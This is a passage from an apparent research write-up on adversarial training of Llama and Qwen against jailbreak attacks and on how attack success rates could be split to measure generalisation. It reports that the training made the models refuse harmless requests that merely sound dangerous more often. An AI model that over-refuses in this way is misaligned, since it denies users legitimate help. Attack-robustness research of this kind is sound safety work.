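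Training for robustness also made the models less likely to help with harmless requests that merely sound dangerous. Llama's score on a test of such requests fell from 0.66 to 0.46 after either continuous adversarial training or DAT. Qwen's fell from 0.75 to 0.54 with continuous adversarial training and to 0.46 with DAT, so some of DAT's additional robustness on Qwen may come from refusing more often. General knowledge scores stayed about the same for Llama and fell by about 2 points for Qwen.

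Hu and colleagues do not report how often attacks succeed on the training prompts, so their results do not allow the split that Ilyas and colleagues made for images. That split would require attacking the same model on the training prompts, on newly generated prompts for the same behaviours, and on prompts written by people. Comparing the first two success rates would show how well robustness carries over to new prompts from the same generator, and comparing the last two would show how much of it depends on the generator.
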